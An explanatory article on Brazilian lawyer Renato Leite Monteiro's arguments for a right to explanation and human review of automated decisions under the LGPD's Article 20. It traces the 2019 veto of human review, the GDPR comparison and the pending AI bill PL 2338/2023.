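# Renato Leite Monteiro on automated decisions, the right to explanation and Brazil's AI bill

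## Monteiro, Brazil's data protection law and the AI bill

Renato Leite Monteiro is a Brazilian lawyer who specialises in data protection, the law on what companies and public bodies may do with information about people. He focuses on automated decisions, such as loan refusals, job rejections and insurance prices that a program produces without human intervention. Since 2018 he has argued that Brazilian law already gives people a right to an explanation of such decisions, and that the hard part is making that right work. The debate centres on the General Data Protection Law (Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados, or LGPD), which Brazil adopted in 2018, and a bill on artificial intelligence, PL 2338/2023, which passed the Senate in December 2024 and was still before the Chamber of Deputies in November 2026.

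### Career

Monteiro took a master's degree in constitutional law at the Federal University of Ceará and then two degrees abroad, at New York University and the National University of Singapore. According to the author's note in *Existe um direito à explicação na Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados* (Monteiro, 2018), he was also a study visitor and consultant in the data protection department of the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg human rights organisation that drew up the first binding international treaty on data protection.

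In Brazil, Monteiro was a partner at the law firm Baptista Luz Advogados. In the acknowledgements to his doctoral thesis, *Desafios para a efetivação do direito à explicação na Lei Geral* (2021), he recalls building the firm's data protection team from nothing. He and Bruno Bioni, a fellow data protection lawyer, founded Data Privacy Brasil, which trains professionals and does research. In the same acknowledgements, he traces both the organisation and the thesis to their friendship, and credits four of the organisation's researchers with discussions that contributed to the thesis.

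Monteiro collaborated actively in the discussions that produced the LGPD, according to the 2018 note. His Oxford Internet Institute profile page, *Renato Monteiro*, says he also took part in drafting it. Neither source credits him with a particular clause, so they show only that he participated in making the law.

The University of São Paulo awarded him his doctorate for his 385-page 2021 thesis on the obstacles to implementing a right to explanation. By then he had joined the privacy team at Twitter. He thanks his colleagues there for letting him combine the job with Data Privacy Brasil and the thesis, and writes that the company showed him data protection in practice in a way no book could. He later became the company's global data protection officer and global head of privacy. According to the Oxford profile, he also oversaw its AI governance structure after it became X. This career matters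 for reading his work because his 2018 paper lists the social media feed among the places where opaque algorithms affect people's rights, and such a feed is the company's main product.

Monteiro no longer works at X. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Renato Leite Monteiro* gives his post as vice president for privacy, data protection and AI at e&, the Emirati technology and telecoms group that formerly traded as Etisalat. The Connected Life Summit's *Dr. Renato Leite Monteiro* lists him as vice president, legal, at e& and adds intellectual property to those areas. Both profiles are undated, but they mention his fellowship at the Oxford Internet Institute, which began in October 2024, so they describe his position after that date.

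### The LGPD and its Article 20

The LGPD is Law 13.709 of 14 August 2018. It came out of almost a decade of discussion, with two public consultations and more than 2,500 contributions by Monteiro's count. Most of it took effect in September 2020, and the penalties in August 2021.

The law applies to companies and public bodies and covers any operation on personal data, defined as information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. Tax numbers, email addresses and locations all qualify. Whoever decides how to use the data (the "controller") must have one of the legal grounds listed in the law, such as consent, the performance of a contract or the protection of credit. The controller must also follow a set of principles, including transparency, which entitles people to clear, precise and easily accessible information about how others use their data, subject to commercial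 and industrial secrecy. People can ask to see their data, have it corrected and, in some cases, have it deleted. The law does not apply to journalism, public security and a few other fields.

Article 20 deals with automated decisions, and it has three working parts.

The article's opening paragraph gives people the right to request a review of decisions that are based solely on automated processing of their personal data and that affect their interests. These expressly include decisions meant to define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality. The 2018 text required the review to be done by a natural person. A 2019 amendment removed those words, and the article no longer specifies whether a human or another program must do the review.

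Under §1, the controller must provide, on request, clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the automated decision. This duty is also subject to commercial and industrial secrecy. Lawyers disagree about whether the article grants a right to an explanation, partly because the word "explanation" does not appear.

If the controller withholds the information on grounds of secrecy, §2 allows the national data protection authority to audit the automated processing for discriminatory aspects.

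Monteiro's 2018 paper opens with a case that shows how these parts work together. A man goes to his bank for a mortgage on his first flat. The manager types in his tax number, which fills in the form automatically, and after a few more details the system returns an interest rate so far above the advertised one that he can't afford the flat. He has no debts and his salary is sufficient. When he asks why the rate is so high, the manager can only say that the program calculates it and the bank's staff have no say in it.

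Suppose the rate counts as a decision made solely by the program. Under Article 20 the man could ask the bank to review it, and ask separately for the criteria and procedures behind it. The bank could answer, or it could claim that its scoring model is a trade secret. If it claimed secrecy, he would depend on the authority, which "may" audit but has no duty to. The audit would cover discrimination, not the broader question of whether the rate was correct or the data behind it accurate. Even if the audit went ahead, nothing in §2 would entitle him to the information the bank withheld. And because Article 20 covers only decisions made "solely" by a program, the bank could have argued that it did not apply if the manager had been free to change the rate, since a person would then have made the decision.

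### The ANPD

The authority in §2 is the ANPD. It started as part of the office of the President of the Republic and became a separate federal body in 2022. In 2025 it became an agency, the Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados, and kept the same initials. It issues regulations under the LGPD, investigates breaches and can fine a company up to 2% of its revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per infraction.

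The ANPD's remit has grown beyond data protection, and opposition to the agency has grown too. Motta (2026), in *Presidente da ANPD rebate ataques por ‘superpoderes’ e defende cerco às redes*, reports a September 2026 interview with the magazine Veja in which the agency's president, Waldemar Ortunho, rejected accusations of censorship and said the criticism came from people opposed to its enforcement work. By 12 November the agency had an interim president, Iagê Zendron Miola, who that day signed an order placing a cooperation project with the United Nations Development Programme under the presidency's direction. According to Queiroz (2026), in *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria para estudos ligados à sua*, the agency had transferred 5.44 million reais to the UN programme, and the project pays outside consultants to study matters central to the agency's own duties. Five of the contracts,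 at 82,846.72 reais each, cover AI, children's data, digital advertising and the handling of personal data by platforms. Auditing a bank's scoring model takes technical staff, and these contracts suggest that the agency still relies on outside consultants for some of its expertise on AI.

### From three bills to one

Brazil's attempt to legislate on AI began with short bills of principle. Several were pending in the Senate at the start of 2022. One of them, PL 5.691/2019, proposed a national AI policy; three others became the starting point for the present bill. Gomes (2024), in *Parecer*, a draft report by the senator who later steered the legislation through, sets out what those three contained:

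- PL 5.051/2019, by Senator Styvenson Valentim, had seven articles. It would have made AI systems always auxiliary to human decision-making and put liability for damage on the system's supervisor.
- PL 21/2020 came from the Chamber of Deputies, where Eduardo Bismarck had proposed it. Its ten articles defined AI, listed principles and left regulation to the existing bodies for each sector.
- PL 872/2021, by Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, had six articles of objectives, requirements for AI systems and guidelines for government.

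Gomes's summary of the three bills includes no procedure for an individual to demand an explanation of a decision. In 2022 the President of the Senate set up a commission of jurists to draft a single text to replace them. Its members included Bioni, Monteiro's co-founder, and Danilo Doneda, a leading figure in Brazilian data protection who had sat on the qualifying panel for Monteiro's thesis. Monteiro testified before the commission on transparency and explanation on 12 May 2022.

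In December 2022, the commission issued a report with a draft bill attached. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then President of the Senate, introduced PL 2338/2023 the following year, and Gomes writes that it largely adopted the jurists' draft. The bill had 45 articles, compared with six to ten in its predecessors, and included a chapter on the rights of people affected by AI systems.

A temporary Senate committee then took up the bill, with Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur (the member who writes the report and the revised text). After nearly 200 amendments, the committee approved a substitute, a complete replacement text, on 5 December 2024. The full Senate adopted it on 10 December. The official record, the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists four senators as opposed: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. The vote also archived the three older bills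 and four others. The bill therefore has two versions, Pacheco's of 2023 and the Senate's of 2024, and only the second is before the Chamber.

### What the bill provides

Pacheco's version, *PL 2338/2023* (2023), went well beyond Article 20 of the LGPD. Its principles included explainability, intelligibility, due process, contestability and the right to answer the case against oneself. Article 8 put explainability and intelligibility into practice by letting a person ask for the criteria and procedures behind a decision (the LGPD's phrase) and for the main factors in that particular decision. The answer had to cover the system's logic, how far the system contributed to the outcome, the data and their source, the weight of each criterion where appropriate, and the ways to contest the result. The operator had fifteen days to reply, extendable once.

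Under two further articles, a person could contest a decision, recommendation or prediction that had relevant legal effects or a significant impact on their interests, and could ask for a human to intervene or review it. If human involvement was proven impossible, the operator had to find another effective way to re-examine the decision in light of the person's arguments.

The Senate text keeps these rights but narrows them. It classifies systems by risk, based on their impact on human life and fundamental rights, Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. Everyone affected by an AI system has a right to know that they are interacting with one, to privacy and data protection, and to freedom from unlawful or abusive discrimination. Only people affected by high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and admission to education, have the rights to an explanation, to contest a result and to human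 review. The explanation must be free and in plain language, but it is subject to commercial and industrial secrecy, as in the LGPD, and a "reasonable" period replaces the fifteen days. How the right to human review applies depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology.

Both versions of the bill leave the protection of personal data to existing legislation, so Article 20 of the LGPD would continue to apply alongside the new law. The two would cover some, but not all, of the same decisions. Article 20 applies to decisions made solely by automated means using personal data, whatever the level of risk and whether or not the program counts as AI. The Senate text requires a high-risk AI system, but it also covers recommendations and predictions, including those that a person takes into account before deciding. The bill would clearly cover a recruiter's decision to follow a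 program's ranking of candidates, but Article 20 might not. Article 20 already covers the man at the bank, while his rights under the bill would depend on whether the bank's system ranked as high-risk.

The ANPD's role changed too. Pacheco's version left the choice of a competent authority to the executive. The Senate's version made the ANPD coordinator of a national system of AI regulation, in which sector regulators keep authority over their own fields. If this becomes law, the body that may audit a secret scoring model under Article 20 will also oversee how companies explain high-risk AI.

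### In the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent its text to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. In April the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ordered the creation of a 33-member special committee, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025). Congresso em Foco reported that Luísa Canziani would chair it and that Aguinaldo Ribeiro, who had been rapporteur for the tax reform, would write the report. The committee's *Plano de Trabalho* (Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023, 2025) scheduled hearings for June to September 2025, followed by the report and the vote. The schedule slipped, and according to Carneiro and Fernandes, in *Informação Técnica*, the committee was still holding seminars in late November, when it met in Fortaleza.

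In June 2026 Hugo Motta postponed the vote, saying that the Chamber's text was still being prepared and that progress depended on prior talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The talks matter because the bill must return to the Senate if the Chamber amends it. By mid-July the vote had been moved to after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 5 November *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) still placed the bill in the Chamber, which is the latest reported position as of early December 2026. The Senate's version therefore remains the only one that either house has passed, and Ribeiro's report could still change any of the provisions on explanation and review.

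In June 2026 the Chamber's committee on science, technology and innovation approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers, which is separate from PL 2338/2023. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), the bill includes a right to human review of automated decisions. The committee's approval does not make it law.

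## Whether the law gives a right to explanation

No article of the LGPD names a right to "explanation", so Monteiro derives one from several provisions. His 2018 paper gives the example of a bank customer who wants to know why a program set his mortgage rate so high. It defines the right as a right to enough intelligible information to understand the logic and criteria others use to process one's data. His doctoral thesis, *Desafios para a efetivação do direito à explicação* (Monteiro, 2021), extends the right to society as well as the individual and adds that the information should let them foresee the effects of the processing. This wider right is harder to derive from the LGPD, because the law gives the rights to information and review to the person the data describe.

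### The text of the LGPD

The argument starts from the transparency principle in Article 6. The principle is too general to settle how much of a scoring model the bank must reveal, but Monteiro treats it as the source of more specific duties.

One of these is in Article 19, on access to data. A person can demand a complete statement of where the data came from, the criteria used and the purpose of the processing, and the controller has fifteen days to provide it. Article 19 applies whether or not a program decides alone, so the customer could still rely on it if the bank showed that the manager had been free to change the rate. But the criteria are those of the processing, so the bank could answer that it looks at income, payment history and the value of the flat without telling him how these produced his rate.

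Article 20 §1 comes closer because it covers the "criteria and procedures" behind the automated decision itself. Monteiro concludes from it that an explanation must include both the data fed into the program and the logic of the decision.

How far that wording goes depends on whether it covers only explanations of how a system works in general or also the reasons for one particular decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi drew this distinction for European law in 2017, and *A (In) Existência de Um Direito à Explicação de Decisões Automatizadas* (Franzolin, Giovanna Voorn Monteiro and De Laurentis, 2025) takes it up for Brazil. The customer would learn from a general explanation that the bank weighs income against debts, and from a particular one that, say, a short credit history had pushed up his rate. "Criteria and procedures" easily covers the general kind, but it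 covers his own case only on a generous reading. Pacheco's version of the AI bill listed the main factors in the particular decision separately, next to the LGPD's phrase, which suggests that its drafters did not think the phrase alone was enough.

Monteiro favors the generous reading because, he argues, nobody can contest a decision without understanding how the system reached it. He makes this point about European law in 2018, and in the thesis he cites the Brazilian authors Souza, Perrone and Magrani, who apply it to the LGPD. Article 20 requires "adequate" information, which they argue must mean adequate for some purpose, chiefly requesting a review. A customer who knows only that the program considers his payment history can ask for a review, but he can't point to the wrong entry in that history. This is the best argument for including individual reasons, since the right of review would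 be of little use without them. But it justifies only as much explanation as a review needs, which may be much less than the full logic of the system.

The last relevant provision is Article 12, on anonymised data. Data that no longer identify anyone normally fall outside the LGPD, but Article 12 allows them to count as personal when someone uses them to build the behavioural profile of an identified person. If the bank's program used anonymised repayment records from the customer's neighbourhood to place him in a risk group, then on Monteiro's reading the customer could ask for those records too. Monteiro takes "identified" broadly, to include a person whom a company knows only by an email address or a browser cookie. This reading is open to challenge, because the LGPD's general definition of personal data also covers people who are "identifiable", while this part of Article 12 mentions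 only an identified person. A court could treat the difference as deliberate.

### The credit-scoring precedents

Monteiro also argues from history. In his account, the LGPD took rights that Brazilian borrowers already had and extended them to everyone.

Monteiro begins with the Consumer Code of 1990. Article 43 gives consumers access to the files that companies keep on them and to the sources of the information. Article 46 releases them from a contract if they had no chance to learn its content beforehand, or if its wording makes it hard to understand. He infers that when an automated decision creates a legal obligation, the consumer may find out how the decision was made, including the criteria and the value given to each attribute. This stretches Article 46, which is about the terms of a contract. The bank customer understood the terms but not how the bank had arrived at them.

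The Positive Credit Registry Law of 2011, which governs databases of people's repayment records, is a much better precedent. Under Article 5, people on the register can learn the main elements and criteria of the risk analysis, subject to business secrecy, and can ask for a review of decisions made exclusively by automated means. Article 20 of the LGPD gives the same two rights, with the same exception for business secrecy, in similar words.

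The courts came to the subject through lawsuits over credit scoring. Monteiro cites Danilo Doneda's figure of about 250,000 cases by 2016, of which 80,000 were in the state of Rio Grande do Sul. Many claimants wanted compensation merely because a score existed. In August 2014, the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional federal law, held the first public hearing in its history, on credit scoring. The consumer movement argued that a score was a database, which would have required the consumer's consent. The central bank and financial companies replied that it was only a method of calculating risk.

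In November 2014 the court sided with the financial companies but attached conditions. Consumers could ask which personal information the company had weighed and where it came from. They could also claim damages if the company used excessive or sensitive information, or if a lender wrongly refused them credit because of incorrect or outdated data. In 2015 the court condensed the main points into Súmula 550, a short statement of its settled case law. The súmula allowed bank customers to learn which facts about them went into the score, but it does not mention the weight of each fact or the logic that connects the facts to the result.

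Monteiro reads a further ruling, from 2016, as recognising a right to explanation for people on whom an automated decision has had a specific effect. But the court was deciding a narrower question, which was when a consumer may sue to make a scoring company produce its documents. It required proof that the consumer had first asked the company, or tried to, and given it a reasonable time to respond, and that the score had caused a refusal of credit. This rule concerns standing to sue and largely leaves open what the company must explain. It might even exclude the man at the bank, who received an offer, though one he couldn't afford.

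Monteiro argues that the court's reasoning should also guide the interpretation of the LGPD, because the law absorbed these rights. He draws support from Rafael Zanatta, who wrote in 2017 that the 2014 ruling was about algorithms and transparency, not just consumers. Zanatta left open whether courts would apply the ruling to other automated decisions.

Monteiro writes that before the LGPD nobody in his opening examples could have demanded an explanation, but he acknowledges in the same passage that credit decisions were an exception. The bank customer seeking a mortgage is therefore his easiest case. The LGPD makes more difference to a job applicant whom a program screens out, or a patient whose health insurer sets a price using genetic data. Neither can rely on Súmula 550, so both need a court to reason by analogy from credit or to read Article 20 broadly.

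### Self-determination and due process

In the thesis, Monteiro looks for grounds for a right to explanation that do not depend on the wording of any one article. The first is informational self-determination, the idea that people should control how others use information about them, which the LGPD lists among its foundations. Justice Ruy Rosado de Aguiar of the Superior Court of Justice had already drawn on the idea in 1995, in a case about how long a credit bureau could keep a debtor's record, when he cited the German right of citizens to know who knows what about them. Monteiro reasons that people can't control the use of their data in an automated decision they don't understand, so a right to self-determination must include a right to explanation.

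Another ground is fairness. Programs increasingly decide who receives a benefit or a service. Monteiro's example is the emergency payments that Brazil introduced during the Covid-19 pandemic. Dataprev, a state technology company, checked applications against 23 government databases, some of them out of date. Rejected applicants often learned that their records did not match but not which records, so they had little chance of correcting the error. The example shows why an explanation is useful, but not that the law already required one.

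Monteiro's most ambitious ground for a right to explanation is informational due process, an idea he takes largely from American scholarship. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale proposed in 2014 that people should be able to inspect and correct the data behind their scores, and that scoring systems should keep a record of the inferences they make. They added that existing American law did not require full due process from credit bureaus, because these are private companies. Monteiro goes further than they did, using their work to argue that a right to explanation can already be recognised in the United States.

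He has better support in Brazil. In 2020 Justice Gilmar Mendes of the Supreme Federal Court, which rules on constitutional questions, wrote that the right to data protection entails informational due process. Mendes was thinking especially of uses of data that expose people to "predictive and peremptory" judgements, which describes credit scoring well. But the case was about a measure requiring telephone companies to share customer data with the national statistics agency, and the court did not have to decide what a company owes someone after an automated refusal.

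Monteiro concludes from due process that the right to explanation goes beyond Article 20, and that withholding meaningful information is a serious violation even when a decision is only partly automated. If the bank manager could have changed the rate but followed the screen, the bank would still owe the customer an explanation. That would close an obvious loophole, but it relies on a general principle to cover partly automated decisions, since the text of Article 20 covers only those made "solely" by automated means.

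Almada and Maranhão (2023), in *Contribuições e limites da Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*, offer a reading closer to the text of the law. They accept that Article 20 covers only decisions made without human involvement, but point out that these include decisions that define a person's profile. A credit score can then be an automated decision in itself, even if a human later decides on the loan. The customer could challenge the score and receive an explanation of the model that produced it. This reading covers scores and profiles, but not every program that advises a human.

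### Is the Brazilian right broader than the European one?

Monteiro claimed in 2018 that Brazil's right to explanation was substantially broader than the GDPR's. Scholars then disagreed about whether the GDPR contained such a right at all. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that it did not. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the non-binding preamble, while the articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved". Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that this requirement amounted to a right to explanation, and that courts should interpret it in a way that helps people exercise their other rights. Monteiro agreed with them and read Article 20 of Brazil's law in the same way.

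The Court of Justice of the European Union has since largely settled the matter. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone operator had turned down a customer after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that invokes trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side. The court had already held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, which is close to Almada and Maranhão's reading of the Brazilian law.

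These rulings weaken Monteiro's comparison, but parts of it still hold. Article 20 requires only that a decision affect a person's interests, whereas its GDPR counterpart, Article 22, requires a legal or similarly significant effect. Almada and Maranhão agree that the Brazilian provision covers more decisions, at least until courts or regulators narrow it. The mortgage would probably qualify under either law, so the difference matters mostly for decisions with smaller effects. On Monteiro's reading of Article 12, the Brazilian law would also cover some anonymised data that the GDPR excludes.

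In 2018 he also argued that the GDPR restricts people's right to object when an automated decision is necessary for a contract or based on their explicit consent. A mortgage could well fall under the contract exception. But the thesis notes that in both cases the GDPR still guarantees human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. The exceptions exist because European law starts from a general prohibition on such decisions. The LGPD has no such prohibition. It lets companies automate decisions and gives people remedies afterwards, which is why Almada and Maranhão describe the Brazilian model as more permissive.

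European customers are now in a stronger position than Brazilian ones to get an explanation. The EU's highest court has confirmed a right to an explanation of the individual result and provided a way to test claims of secrecy. Brazilian customers have only the ANPD's optional audit for discrimination. Mulholland and Frajhof, whom Monteiro cites, point out that because the audit depends on a claim of secrecy, a customer who receives a useless explanation may have less protection than one who receives none.

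Monteiro conceded in the thesis that the Brazilian rules were broader on some points and narrower on others, but concluded that the LGPD guaranteed a right to explanation more consistently than the GDPR. That position was reasonable in 2021 but has been hard to defend since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, even though the LGPD still covers a wider range of decisions.

### What Brazilian lawyers and the ANPD make of it

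Few of the Brazilian authors in this debate reject the right outright. In the thesis, Monteiro finds broad agreement that lawyers can derive it by combining the LGPD's principles, the right of access and Article 20, but uncertainty about whether it is a right to explanation in the full sense. Almada and Maranhão list explanation among the rights in Article 20, along with review and the possibility of an audit.

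Franzolin and colleagues are more doubtful. They say the right both exists and does not exist, because Article 20 supplies a legal basis for it but the LGPD never grants it expressly, as the AI bill would. They also find that any right to an explanation after a decision remains limited. Their contrast with the bill shows that Monteiro's argument lacks a legal text setting out what the explanation must contain. It does not refute him, since legislators often spell out a right that lawyers had already inferred from an older law. For very complex systems, they suggest telling people which factors influenced the decision, without explaining the internal workings. That would answer the bank customer's question and require less of the bank than explaining the program's whole logic.

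The ANPD has begun to work on the problem. On 15 May 2025 it published Technical Note 12/2025, which summarises 124 contributions on AI and automated decisions from companies, civil society organisations, academics and public institutions. *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions*, by the Brazilian data protection lawyer Furtado, reports that many contributors stressed transparency and explainability, and that a common concern was the effect of automated decisions on credit, employment and digital profiling. Furtado writes that it remains unclear how the right in Article 20 works in practice when AI is involved. Because the note summarises other people's views, it does not establish how much a bank must disclose. But it is part of the ANPD's regulatory agenda for 2025–26, and a regulation could settle whether "criteria and procedures" means the bank's general method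 or the reasons for one customer's rate.

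## Whether a person must review automated decisions

An explanation describes how a program reached a decision, while a review reopens the decision and may change it. In a human review, a person must do this. Article 20 of the LGPD still grants a right to review, but it no longer requires the reviewer to be human.

Suppose a bank's program refuses a woman a loan because her file shows a debt that she paid off last year. An explanation would tell her that the debt counted against her, but it would not get her the loan. In a review, the bank could delete the debt and run the application again, and the program might approve it without anyone at the bank reading her file. She would need a person to review the decision if the data were correct but she still had good reason to object, for example if she missed some payments during an illness that is now over and the program cannot take that into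 account.

### How the requirement disappeared

The LGPD of August 2018 gave people the right to a review "por pessoa natural" (by a natural person, the legal term for a human being as opposed to a company). In December 2018, in the last days of Michel Temer's presidency, Provisional Measure 869 deleted those words. It kept the right to a review but allowed a program to carry it out. The measure, which also created the ANPD, was a presidential decree that took effect at once but would lapse unless Congress turned it into law.

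When Congress converted the measure into law in 2019, it tried to restore the requirement for human review. It added a paragraph, §3, requiring a natural person to do the review, as provided in regulations from the ANPD. Those regulations had to take into account the nature and size of the organisation or the volume of its data processing.

This rule was more flexible than the 2018 one, but its limits were unclear. The ANPD might have been able to exempt small companies altogether, or only to give them easier procedures and longer deadlines. The paragraph also did not indicate whether processing more data should count for or against requiring human review. A company that processes millions of records would find human review harder to organise, but would probably also have more money to pay for it.

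President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed §3 on 8 July 2019, when he signed the rest of the bill as Law 13.853. He gave Congress his reasons in the Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019). He argued that opening every solely automated decision to human review would make many companies' business plans unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would affect how financial institutions analyse credit risk. He expected it to harm the quality of guarantees and the volume and price of lending, with effects on inflation and monetary policy. The ministries responsible for the economy and for science and technology, the Comptroller General's office and the central bank had recommended the veto.

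In his reasons, Bolsonaro ignored the instruction in §3 to consider an organisation's size, which dealt with his concern about start-ups. He also treated the number of decisions open to review as the number a company would have to review. A lender that turns down ten thousand applicants, for example, needs reviewers only for those who ask for a review.

The concern about credit is more serious, because lenders would have to pay for the reviews and might pass the cost on to borrowers, but the veto message doesn't estimate that cost. When someone used Brazil's access to information law to request the technical opinions behind the veto, the government replied that lawyers' professional secrecy covered them. There was also no experience with the rule to draw on, because Article 20 took effect only in September 2020, after the requirement for a human reviewer had been removed.

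A coalition of civil society groups, among them Intervozes, asked Congress to reverse at least three of the President's nine vetoes to the bill, including the one on human review. According to Congresso em Foco's *Propostas sobre proteção de dados pessoais são debatidas no Congresso*, the coalition argued that the vetoes disregarded two years of debate between legislators, companies and civil society. In September 2019 Congress overturned five of the vetoes and upheld three, leaving only the one on human review undecided.

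That vote came on 2 October. Davi Alcolumbre, who was presiding, asked the parties to withdraw their requests for separate votes on particular vetoes so that Congress could decide them in a single ballot. Orlando Silva refused on behalf of the Communist Party of Brazil. In the transcript, Congresso Nacional's *18ª Sessão Conjunta* (2019), he says that the protection of personal data is a very relevant subject and that he hopes to persuade his colleagues to overturn the veto. He also points out that Senator Eduardo Gomes, who later became rapporteur for the AI bill, had proposed adding data protection to the individual guarantees in the Constitution.

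The official result sheet, Congresso Nacional's *Resultado geral da apuração da cédula* (2019), lists §3 as set aside for a separate vote. To override the veto, Silva's side needed a majority of the full membership of each house, at least 257 deputies and 41 senators, so every absence helped the President. Congress upheld the veto that evening. Serpro, the federal data-processing company, reported in *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019) that another machine could now do the review.

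Companies may still use human reviewers. But this history makes it hard to argue that "review" in Article 20 still implies a person, because a court that read it that way would be restoring a requirement that Congress failed to keep. The GDPR expressly guarantees human intervention in some cases, but this gives the argument little support. Almada and Maranhão trace the differences between the Brazilian and European rules to the wording that Brazil's legislators chose, and in Article 20 the legislators chose not to require a human reviewer.

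### Monteiro's position

Monteiro's first paper on the subject came out in December 2018, the same month as the provisional measure. He wrote it before the measure, since he describes the ANPD as not yet created. He therefore presents human review as part of the law, a right separate from the right to explanation. He writes that human review is meant to protect people from discrimination by the algorithms that make the decisions.

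Monteiro had doubts about how well human review would work. In theory, a reviewer would disregard anything the system should not have used, such as excessive or sensitive data. But he asked whether a person's decision would be any less biased than the system's, and did not answer the question.

In a footnote he added a safeguard requiring the reviewer to disclose the criteria they used. He based this duty on the LGPD's general principle of transparency. Article 20 §1 would have been a weaker basis, because it covers the criteria behind an automated decision, and here a person would have made the final one. Without the safeguard, the bank would have to explain a program's refusal to the woman who applied for a loan, but it might not have to explain an employee's decision to uphold that refusal.

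The same paper suggests a possible way around the later veto, at least for credit. The Positive Credit Registry Law of 2011 grants a right to review without specifying who must do it, but Monteiro reads it as guaranteeing review by a person. The veto did not change that law, so the woman could argue that it still entitles her to a human reviewer. A bank would answer that Congress says so explicitly when it wants to require a human, as it did in the LGPD of 2018. The bank probably has the better argument, but the question is more open under the 2011 law than under Article 20.

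When Monteiro completed his thesis in 2021, the veto had stood for almost two years. He records strong criticism of Article 20 for defining automated decisions too narrowly and for no longer providing for human review. He does not discuss the second criticism at length, remarking that the subject would be enough for another thesis, but he writes that human participation is extremely necessary in some domains and contexts despite the removal. He presents this as a matter of prudence, not as a duty that Article 20 still imposes.

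He does not list the domains there, but the preceding pages suggest how an organisation might identify them. It should consider which rights are at stake and whether the system's opacity, error rate and accuracy call for closer human supervision. When deciding how people can challenge a decision, it should consider what the law requires, what is technically possible, what a review would cost and how much harm a wrong decision would do. One of his examples is a fraud check that blocks someone's social benefits because of a faulty database or a badly chosen criterion. On these tests it would be a clear case for a human reviewer, since the person may depend on the money and the program would repeat errors like these.

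Monteiro's emphasis changed after the law dropped the right to human review. In 2018 he described that right, which covered anyone whose interests were affected by a solely automated decision. In 2021 he argued for human involvement where the circumstances called for it.

### The question returns in 2022

At Monteiro's hearing on 12 May 2022, Filipe Medon, a member of the commission of jurists, asked the panel whether the AI bill should restore review by a natural person and, if so, whether the duty should vary by organisation, as it would have under the vetoed §3.

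Victor Marcel Pinheiro, who was chairing in person, added that some systems make millions of decisions in a very short time, and cited research showing that people could not review them all. He asked what other forms of human intervention might work when someone contests a decision.

According to the transcript published by the Senado Federal, Monteiro chose to answer several questions together, speaking about transparency and about fitting an explanation to the person who receives it. He said that people should be able to challenge a decision, but did not say whether a human should consider the challenge. Each speaker had only four minutes for a long list of questions, so his silence on this point is weak evidence that he had changed his mind. Another panellist, Bianca Kremer, said she would have liked to discuss human review but did not have time.

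Two of the panellists did answer Medon. Bruno Miragem, who had spoken mainly about consumer law, called a right to human review in every situation "absolutely impracticable". He proposed tying the duty to the level of risk and the seriousness of the possible harm. As an alternative, he suggested that people affected by a system could request an audit of its criteria, without a review of individual decisions.

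Diego Machado tended to think there was no need to restore human review. He saw it as only one form of human intervention, which he thought should happen throughout a system's life. For example, people should keep records of how they build and train the system, and trusted outsiders should have some access to those records. Still, his main theme at the hearing was that people must be able to contest automated decisions, and he counted the existing right of review as one way to do so.

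Machado also told the commission that an explanation is not a justification. A company can accurately describe how its program reached a result without giving a good reason for limiting someone's rights. This distinction fits poorly with his view that human review is unnecessary, because a second program can check the first one's calculation, but someone at the company has to defend the rule behind it. Machado could reply that the company should do this once for the whole system, not for each complaint.

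### One refused loan, a million decisions a day

For the woman with the paid-off debt, an automated review could be quicker than a human one and just as good. If the problem is the illness, an automated review would help her much less. The same program with the same data will presumably refuse her again, and a different program will help only if its designers anticipated her circumstances. Critics of the removal can draw on Monteiro's thesis, which derives the right of review from informational self-determination and informational due process. If people are entitled to a fair procedure, they need someone who can consider an argument the system was not built to consider.

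The result of an automated review is itself a decision made solely by a program, so under the wording of Article 20 the woman could ask for that result to be reviewed too, and keep asking until a person made the decision.

Restoring the words "por pessoa natural" ("by a natural person") would not be enough to help the person affected by a decision. The bank manager in Monteiro's 2018 mortgage example is a natural person, yet he can only read out the rate on his screen. A review by someone like him would satisfy the old Article 20 but leave the decision unchanged. A useful reviewer needs the authority to overrule the program and time to read the file. In a footnote, Monteiro adds a duty to give reasons, which would also make it easier to detect the reviewer's own bias.

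The objection about millions of decisions is weaker than it seems, because both the 2018 wording and §3 provided for review only on request. If a payment company's fraud filter made a million decisions a day, one in a thousand led to a request, and each review took fifteen minutes, the company would need about 31 people working eight-hour days. If one in a hundred led to a request, it would need more than 300. A large company could treat 31 reviewers as part of customer service, but paying 300 could bankrupt a start-up. The cost therefore depends heavily on how often people request a review, and neither Bolsonaro's message nor the discussion at the hearing included an estimate of how often they would.

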